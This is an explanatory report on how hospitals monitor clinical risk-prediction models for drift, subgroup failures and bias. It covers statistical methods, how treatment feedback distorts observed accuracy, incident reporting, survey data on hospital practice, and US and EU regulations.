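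The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a simple way to check whether one measurement has changed. For every possible value, it compares the share of patients below that value before and after some date, and takes the largest difference. Other tests compare many measurements at once, but Dolin and colleagues warn that these need more patients and can easily miss a change when there are many inputs. A hospital can also chart the model's scores. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* does this for programs that read chest X-rays. It keeps a CUSUM of how often a program reports each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and signals when the program begins to report a finding too often or too rarely.

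If 10% of patients deteriorate, a group with four cases a month has about 40 patients a month. If a laboratory change raises the share of these patients with a missing test result from 10% to 25%, a statistical test with the same error rates as before needs about 33 patients to detect the change. Detection would then take less than a month instead of seven.

But a change in inputs doesn't necessarily cause harm. If a hospital starts admitting more people over 80, and the model predicts as well for them as for anyone else, a test for input changes will raise an alarm even though the predictions are no worse. Harm can also occur while the inputs stay the same. A new drug can lower the risk for patients whose measurements look the same as before, which makes their scores wrong. Nurses might start responding more slowly to alerts for one group, which can harm that group without changing the inputs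 or scores. And if a model has failed a group since its first day, there may be no change to detect. Monitoring inputs is useful for catching broken data feeds, but it can't replace monitoring outcomes.

Dolin and colleagues therefore look for ways to test performance with fewer labels. One is to use a substitute label that is available sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or a billing code instead of a confirmed diagnosis. Another is active labelling, in which a program chooses which patients' records an expert should check, such as those with the most uncertain predictions. They cite earlier work in which choosing patients this way kept the test valid and made it more likely to detect a change.

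Billing codes and active labelling both have weak points for marginalized groups. A billing code can repeat the fault of the care-management score, which used cost as a proxy for illness. Active labelling helps when an expert can see the answer in the data, as with an image, but an expert can't label a death that hasn't happened yet or an infection that nobody tested for.

Dolin and colleagues also propose testing where a model's errors fall instead of how many it makes. They mark each prediction as right or wrong and test whether the joint pattern of patient characteristics and correct predictions has changed. Suppose accuracy rises by 2 percentage points for 900 patients and falls by 18 points for the other 100. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the pattern changes, which this test could detect. It would not identify the 100 patients, and the paper lists identifying such patients as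 an open problem. The paper argues for this approach but does not try it in a hospital.

### When treatment makes a good model look wrong

Even prompt and accurate outcomes can mislead once staff act on the scores, because successful treatment makes a correct alert look false.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. In each group, the model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Treatment prevents half of the deteriorations that would otherwise occur among the patients who receive it. Staff treat every flagged patient in group A but only a quarter of those in group B.

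| | Either group without treatment | Group A as recorded | Group B as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The model is equally good for both groups, but monitoring would make it appear worse for A, even though four times as many deteriorations were prevented in A as in B. A hospital that responded by adjusting the model for A would be fixing the wrong problem and would mistake the neglect of B for good performance.

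*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and precision by about 65%, though the model had not changed. Only the share of unflagged patients who stay well (the bottom row of the table) was unaffected, and that holds only if the model influences care through its alerts alone.

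Conversely, steady performance can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that keep their accuracy in use while harming patients. If a model predicts that some patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors therefore withhold treatment that would have helped, the deaths will confirm the prediction.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to hide the scores for a random sample of patients and measure the model's performance on those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on a model, hiding its scores may put those patients at risk. The method is also slow for small groups. If the hospital hides scores for 10% of patients, it will need about six years to collect 29 cases from a group that has four cases a month.

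A second approach is to monitor only the patients whom staff did not treat, because treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. These patients mostly have low scores, so their average results don't represent everyone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a CUSUM can still work if it compares predicted and observed risk among patients with similar scores. This method assumes either that doctors decide whom to treat using only the score and other recorded facts, or that any hidden difference between treated and untreated patients stays the same over time. The second assumption fails if doctors lose faith in the model and start relying on unrecorded signs. In a simulated worst case, this cut the chance of detecting a real change by 30%.

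Feng and colleagues also found that false alarms were more common than planned when there was little baseline data, as there would be for a small group. When simulated doctors treated nearly everyone above a threshold, the chart took much longer to detect a change confined to the highest-risk patients, because hardly any of them were left untreated. A fault affecting high-risk patients could therefore go unnoticed longest in the group where staff treat those patients most consistently.

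Feng and colleagues applied the method to real data from a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method detected that the model lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version of the model that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, used simulations to compare ways of monitoring a model that predicts readmission, where doctors can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up visit after five days. The monitors tracked overall precision, precision within chosen groups, or whether predicted risks were too extreme in any of the groups. They tested each monitor both with doctors free to choose who got a follow-up visit and with the visits partly randomized. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest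 to detect a change and sometimes among the slowest.

Checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely method to detect a real change, and it did about as well without randomization as with it. However, the result is hard to explain to a clinician, and an alarm may mean that the model was never well calibrated for that group. Without randomization, the method also depends on doctors basing their decisions only on recorded facts. Monitoring precision within groups was sensitive to failures in a group the researchers had named beforehand, but it needs more initial data to set a baseline for each group.

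Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many deteriorations the model's alerts prevented and add them back. In group A, 60 patients deteriorated and treatment kept another 40 from deteriorating. Of the 100 who would have deteriorated without the alerts, the model missed 20, so its true sensitivity is 1 − 20/100, or 80%. To estimate the 40, the hospital needs to know how many more patients it treats than it did before using the model and how effective the treatment is.

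In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. On real patients, the estimate of the treatment's benefit has to account for every reason doctors treat some people and not others, and no test can confirm that it does. The method also handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a ward score that changes every hour.

Comparing groups requires a separate estimate of prevented cases for each one. If the hospital used the average of 25 prevented cases for both A and B, the corrected sensitivity would be 76% for A and 83% for B. The true sensitivity is 80% for both, so the corrected figures would still show a false gap.

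### Searching for groups that nobody named

All these monitors require someone to choose the groups, but a model may fail people with a combination of traits that nobody thought to check, such as older women transferred from nursing homes at night. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a program called AFISP that searches for such groups.

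Researchers tested AFISP on a model that predicts deterioration, using 60,998 hospital stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals and 91 patient characteristics, mostly illnesses. AFISP first looks for the tenth of patients, defined by those characteristics, for whom the model does worst. It then looks for short rules that describe them, with at most three characteristics each. It found 13 groups. The model did worst for patients with anaemia and lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.986 overall. Nine of the 13 groups involved more than one characteristic, so checking one at a time would have missed them. In a follow-up test, adding training records from the worst group improved the model for that group and for patients as a whole.

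Testing many groups can flag some by chance. An exhaustive program that Subbaswamy and colleagues used for comparison examined 34,716 groups. Even if the model were equally good for all of them, tests at the 5% level would flag about 1,700. The program flagged 748, many of them overlapping. To limit chance findings, AFISP requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows and ignores groups in which the model's errors are only slightly larger.

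That probably isn't enough, because AFISP appears to test its groups on the same patients it used to find them, and the groups with the worst results in any dataset look bad partly by chance. Its p-values also look too small. For patients with lung disease and no infection, the interval for the AUC ran from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the cut-off of 0.944, yet the reported p-value was below 0.0001. A hospital should treat poor performance in a group found this way as a suspicion and test it on new patients.

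The AUC tends to be lower when patients' risks are similar, so a low AUC in some of the 13 groups may not reflect a fault in the model. For example, most patients in the sepsis and respiratory failure groups are very ill.

The search can miss real failures, too. In simulated data with one group on which the model performed poorly, AFISP found the group 83.4% of the time and the exhaustive program found it 94.6% of the time. Subbaswamy and colleagues had created that group by scrambling its recorded outcomes, so the programs were detecting wrong labels, which they could not distinguish from bad predictions. An under-tested group is even harder to detect, because its missing diagnoses can make the model look accurate. A search also cannot find a group that is absent from the data or that its list of characteristics doesn't describe, and the 91 characteristics included age and sex but not race.

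*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a related method that tests for groups in which performance has fallen unusually far over time or between hospitals. It recommends first asking clinicians for the smallest group and the smallest fall worth finding, which prevents the search from returning hundreds of trivial results.

The betting approach lets an auditor search for a failing group and test for the failure at the same time. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, the auditor uses past patients to guess which group the model is failing and how badly, then bets on the patients who come next. If the model appeared to fail a group only by chance, these bets will not win anything on average, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds despite the search. Detecting a failure in a small group still requires enough new cases from that group.

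## Incident reports, hospital surveys and legal duties to check

Many hospitals have no statistician to run the tests described above, and most patients never learn that a model scored them. Reports from patients and staff could reveal some of the harm that nobody measures. Surveys give a rough idea of how many hospitals check their models, and a few laws require some checking.

### What incident databases leave out

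The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and patients can also submit reports. This reporting works for failures that someone can see, such as a pump that delivers ten times the intended dose. If a ward model gives a low score to a patient who is about to deteriorate, no alert appears, and the nurse and the family have no reason to think one was due. The FDA also doesn't regulate every model in a hospital's record system as a device, so the database doesn't cover some failures.

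The AI Incident Database, where REACH VET has an entry, covers harms linked to AI in any field and relies largely on news stories. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* mentions that the database's newest entry at the time was about police in New Orleans who had used banned facial-recognition software. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe such collections as accident catalogues that focus on large, one-off events. An entry usually records that someone raised a concern, but not how many people the system scored or how many it harmed in each group, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it. A failure that no journalist hears about, for example in a small rural hospital, is also unlikely to get an entry.

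*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for a different kind of database, in which many people report their experience of a single system. Individual reports can reveal harms that no auditor thought to look for, and combining the reports makes it possible to act on them.

### Testing for too many complaints from one group

Dai and colleagues propose a statistical test for such a database. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who dealt with the system. The operator picks a factor β and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that

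share of reports > β × share of users

If 10% of a hospital's patients speak little English and β is 1.5, the alarm goes off once the evidence shows that more than 15% of reports come from them.

A high share of reports can mean that a group suffers more harm or that it reports harm more readily. By Bayes' rule, the two effects multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report

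Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone. Readiness is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the same figure for everyone. To draw a conclusion about harm, the operator has to assume that no group's readiness exceeds some limit b. A group flagged at β then has a relative risk of at least β/b. In an example from the paper, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at no less than 1.4 times the average rate.

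Suppose a hospital has 9,000 patients in group A and 1,000 (10%) in group B. A model harms 450 patients in A, and one in five of them reports it, which makes 90 reports. The table shows four possibilities for B.

| Group B | Harmed | Reports | B's share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed twice as often as A, reports as readily | 100 | 20 | 18% |
| Harmed twice as often, reports half as readily | 100 | 10 | 10% |
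| Harmed twice as often, reports a quarter as readily | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Harmed as often, reports twice as readily | 50 | 20 | 18% |

The limit b matters because the first and last rows produce identical reports, but b limits only *over*-reporting. In the second row the harm to B is invisible, and in the third B appears to be better served than A. An alarm is therefore informative if the assumption holds, but B may still be harmed when there is no alarm. Patients who don't speak the hospital's language, distrust the hospital or don't know that a model was involved are likely to under-report, and these are often the patients whom the training data under-represents.

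Some people whom the system did not harm will also file reports. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this if the reporting rates of harmed and unharmed people are known. Suppose 2% of a group's unharmed members and 4% of its harmed members file a report. If 3% of the whole group report, half of its members were harmed. In practice, the rates for harmed and unharmed people can't be calculated from reports alone.

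### How many reports it takes

Reports arrive one at a time, so Dai and colleagues adapt the betting test described earlier, keeping a separate wealth for each group. For the group with 10% of patients and β of 1.5, the largest bet they allow multiplies the wealth by 1.85 when a report comes from the group and by 0.85 when it comes from anyone else. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups at 10%, the test flags a group only when its wealth reaches 290. If 30% of reports come from the group, that takes about 80 reports in all. A group with 2% of patients and 6% of reports is also over-represented by a factor of three, but flagging it takes about 470 reports.

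Their main example is heart inflammation (myocarditis) after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran the betting test on reports to VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, in the order the reports arrived, and used national vaccination figures to estimate each age and sex group's share of the people vaccinated. With β set to 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β set to 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports, on 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

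This success came under favourable conditions. Myocarditis is a specific diagnosis that a doctor can connect to a recent injection, and health professionals and manufacturers have to report some events to VAERS. The researchers also knew which side effect to look for, although they note that case reports in early 2021 might have suggested it to someone at the time. The VAERS reports contained no information on race or ethnicity, so no test could have used them to compare racial groups.

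A second example used mortgage applications to three large US lenders in 2019. The harm was the refusal of an applicant with a healthy level of debt relative to income. No database of complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one. Applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal in one version (90% did) and the least likely in another (10%). With β at 1.2, the betting test took between 403 and 638 reports on average to flag its first group, whose true risk was 65% to 70% above average. With β at 1.8, it took between 4,629 and 16,425 reports on average.

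The test therefore worked fairly well even when many reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. But reporting in the simulation depended on applicants' finances, not directly on their race, age or sex. The simulation did not include a group whose members do not report harm because they expect nobody to listen.

A single hospital could not use this method, because it will not receive 400 complaints about one ward score. A vendor or national regulator might be able to if it collected reports on the same model from hundreds of hospitals. Staff reports could also help, since a nurse who finds a patient collapsing without any alert knows that the model missed someone.

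### How many hospitals check their models

The best evidence on what hospitals do comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 round in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, using local data, according to MedTech Dive.

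The headline figure of 44% seems to leave out hospitals that had tested only some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government brief on the same survey, reports that 44% of the hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias in 2023, and another 29% had checked some or a few.

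| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that use predictive models | 66% | 71% |
| *Of those:* checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored or evaluated all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals doing any check for bias barely changed, but hospitals checked more of their models. By 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 57% of those had checked most of their models for bias, which is about 40% of all US hospitals.

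Hospitals with more resources are more likely to test their models locally. In Nong's analysis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, local testing was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system, or had built their own models instead of using one from their record-system vendor. But hospitals that buy a model have more need of a local test, because the model was trained on other hospitals' patients.

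The 2024 round shows the same divide. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use models, and count those that checked or monitored all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses models, 2024 | Checked for bias, 2023 | Checked for bias, 2024 | Monitored after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a larger system | 86% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
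| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 45% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading record-system vendor | 90% | 45% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 50% | 42% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in bias checks between independent hospitals and those in larger systems grew from 16 to 31 percentage points in a year. Only about 170 of the independent hospitals in the sample used models, so their 31% rate of bias checks could be off by about seven points, which is far too little to explain the gap. Patients at an independent hospital are less likely to have a model involved in their care, and if they do, the hospital is less likely to have tested it for bias.

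*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* uses the survey's 2025 round, which 2,351 hospitals answered between April and October that year.

### What a yes on the survey means

Hospitals reported what share of their models had been evaluated for bias with their own data. The survey question's example of such an evaluation was checking for equal rates of false alarms across patients "from different races, conditions, or other factors". A hospital that compared false alarms only between patients with and without diabetes could truthfully report that it had evaluated the model for bias.

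The example is unfortunate, because comparing only false alarms can make the group with the most missed cases look well served. The survey also did not ask which groups hospitals compared, how many patients were in each, what they found or whether they changed anything, so a hospital that ignored a large gap counts the same as one that fixed a gap.

The person who knew most about the hospital's IT was supposed to fill in the form, but in 2024, 21% answered "don't know" on bias and 18% on monitoring after launch. These answers appear to be included in the total, which would mean that only about 5% said outright that they had checked none of their models for bias. Some of the "don't know" hospitals may do checks that their IT department never hears about, but in others probably nobody does them.

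Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported checking most of their models for accuracy and 83% for bias, compared with 72% and 55% of non-profit hospitals. In 2023, the two for-profit figures were both 85%. For-profit hospitals often belong to large chains, and a likely explanation for the matching figures is that a few chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. The brief similarly attributes growth in some uses of AI partly to decisions by whole hospital systems. If chains did answer this way, these percentages reflect far fewer independent judgements than there are hospitals.

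Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. *From exchange to action*, which used the same survey, notes that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to answer. The analysts gave more weight to responding hospitals of the types that often didn't respond, which corrects for size and location but not for attitude. Hospitals that skipped the survey may also check their models less than similar hospitals that answered. If 40% of the hospitals that skipped it had checked most of their models for bias, the true figure would be about 49% instead of 57%.

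### Surveillance plans and published papers

Documents that companies and researchers have to write anyway don't depend on anyone's memory. Dolin and colleagues, who argue for statistical monitoring, cite a figure that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. The figure seems to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), in which Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the public approval documents of 692 AI devices. They found that 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after approval and 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people the device was tested on.

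The original finding is narrower than the version people repeat. It concerns what the public summaries contain, and a company may monitor its product without mentioning this in a summary. But even if every company monitored its product, a hospital could seldom learn from the summaries whether the device had been tested on patients like its own.

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models Used for Precision Health* (Rountree and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19. None of them evaluated a fairness metric, a formal measure of how far a model's performance differs between groups. The sample is small and covers only two diseases. Some of the models were also fitted separately for women and men, which can serve part of the same purpose as a fairness metric.

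### The US ban on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A May 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term is not limited to AI and includes triage flowcharts as well as software.

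Section 92.210 bans discrimination through the use of these tools. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had two continuing duties under it. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool that does.

Most prediction models use age or sex, so the duties apply to them. The duty to search doesn't cover a score based only on vital signs and laboratory results. Such a score can still work less well for one group, and the general ban still applies to it. The rule also doesn't define a reasonable effort as testing the model on each group, so a hospital might comply with a much weaker review, such as asking the vendor.

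In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include § 92.210, and states that the other provisions remain in force.

### The end of the federal model label

A second set of US rules, called HTI-1, applied to companies that sell record systems. A company that wanted federal certification for its software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool that came with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among these facts who built the tool and who paid for it, the population it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed and how the company would monitor it. People in the field call this set of facts a model card.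 Companies also had to manage the tools' risks, and all these requirements applied from January 2025.

On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, released a rule called HTI-5. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule eliminates the model cards. According to GAO, it takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January 2027.

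Model cards could have shown who was in the training data, which has repeatedly been unclear for commercial models such as Epic's Deterioration Index, although they did not prove that a tool worked for any particular patients. About 80% of the hospitals that use predictive models have at least one from the company that supplies their record system. From the end of December, these hospitals will depend on what that company chooses to disclose.

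The survey results can't show whether either set of rules changed what hospitals do, because hospitals answered the 2024 round between April and September, before the model cards were required and the duties under § 92.210 began. Some hospitals may have started checking more models in preparation.

### The device regulator

A model that counts as a medical device also needs clearance from the FDA. For monitoring, the agency has relied more on advice than on rules. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would track a device's performance after release and to describe the plan in their application. Such guidance does not bind companies, even in final form. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of these devices in real use.

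### Europe: duties on paper until 2027 or 2028

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of "high-risk" systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Dai and colleagues also point to two articles of the Act on reports from individuals.

The duties for high-risk systems have not started. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act, and its changes took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include emergency triage software, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI that is part of a product already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among these products and gives their original date as August 2027.

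One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that has to monitor its model without knowing what regulators will accept may waste money on the wrong checks. But the delay has a lasting effect, because stand-alone systems that reach the market before December 2027 come under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private clinic could use an older model for many years without these duties. The exemption might also discourage retraining a model to serve women better, if that counted as a substantial modification.

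The amendments also make it easier to check for bias using sensitive data such as ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. Until now, the AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect bias. The exception now covers other AI systems and models too. Those using the data must show that it is strictly necessary, consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, limit who can see it and delete it in time. Orrick stresses that the change creates no obligation to look for bias. The change also doesn't help hospitals that never recorded ethnicity.

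### Whether to require checks

ONC justifies deregulation partly on cost. It argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that developers will have more time for what hospitals need, and that easier certification will bring more competitors into the market. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports claimed savings of about $1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, so dropping model cards alone would save less.

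According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC also justified the proposed change by citing the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a fair point, since nobody seems to have shown that the 31 facts helped a doctor or hospital make better decisions. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, so the lack of evidence is weak grounds for concluding that the cards were useless.

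A better objection to mandatory checks is that a harmful model can pass them. The care-management score, for instance, would have passed a test against its own label, and a certificate based on such a test could make staff less suspicious of the model. Small hospitals that can't afford the checks might also give up models that help their patients.

Voluntary checking has left the largest gaps at the hospitals with the least money. Patients' complaints can't fill these gaps, because patients don't know when a model should have raised an alert and didn't. Hospitals also have little incentive to look for problems that could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits, and vendors have even less.

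A vendor can pool cases from all its customers, so it can detect a widespread failure in a small group much sooner than one hospital can. But only the hospital can find out whether its own staff respond to alerts equally or whether its laboratory has changed a test. In the United States, Section 1557 places the duty to look for discrimination on the hospital, and after 28 December the certification rules will no longer require the vendor to provide information that would help the hospital do this.
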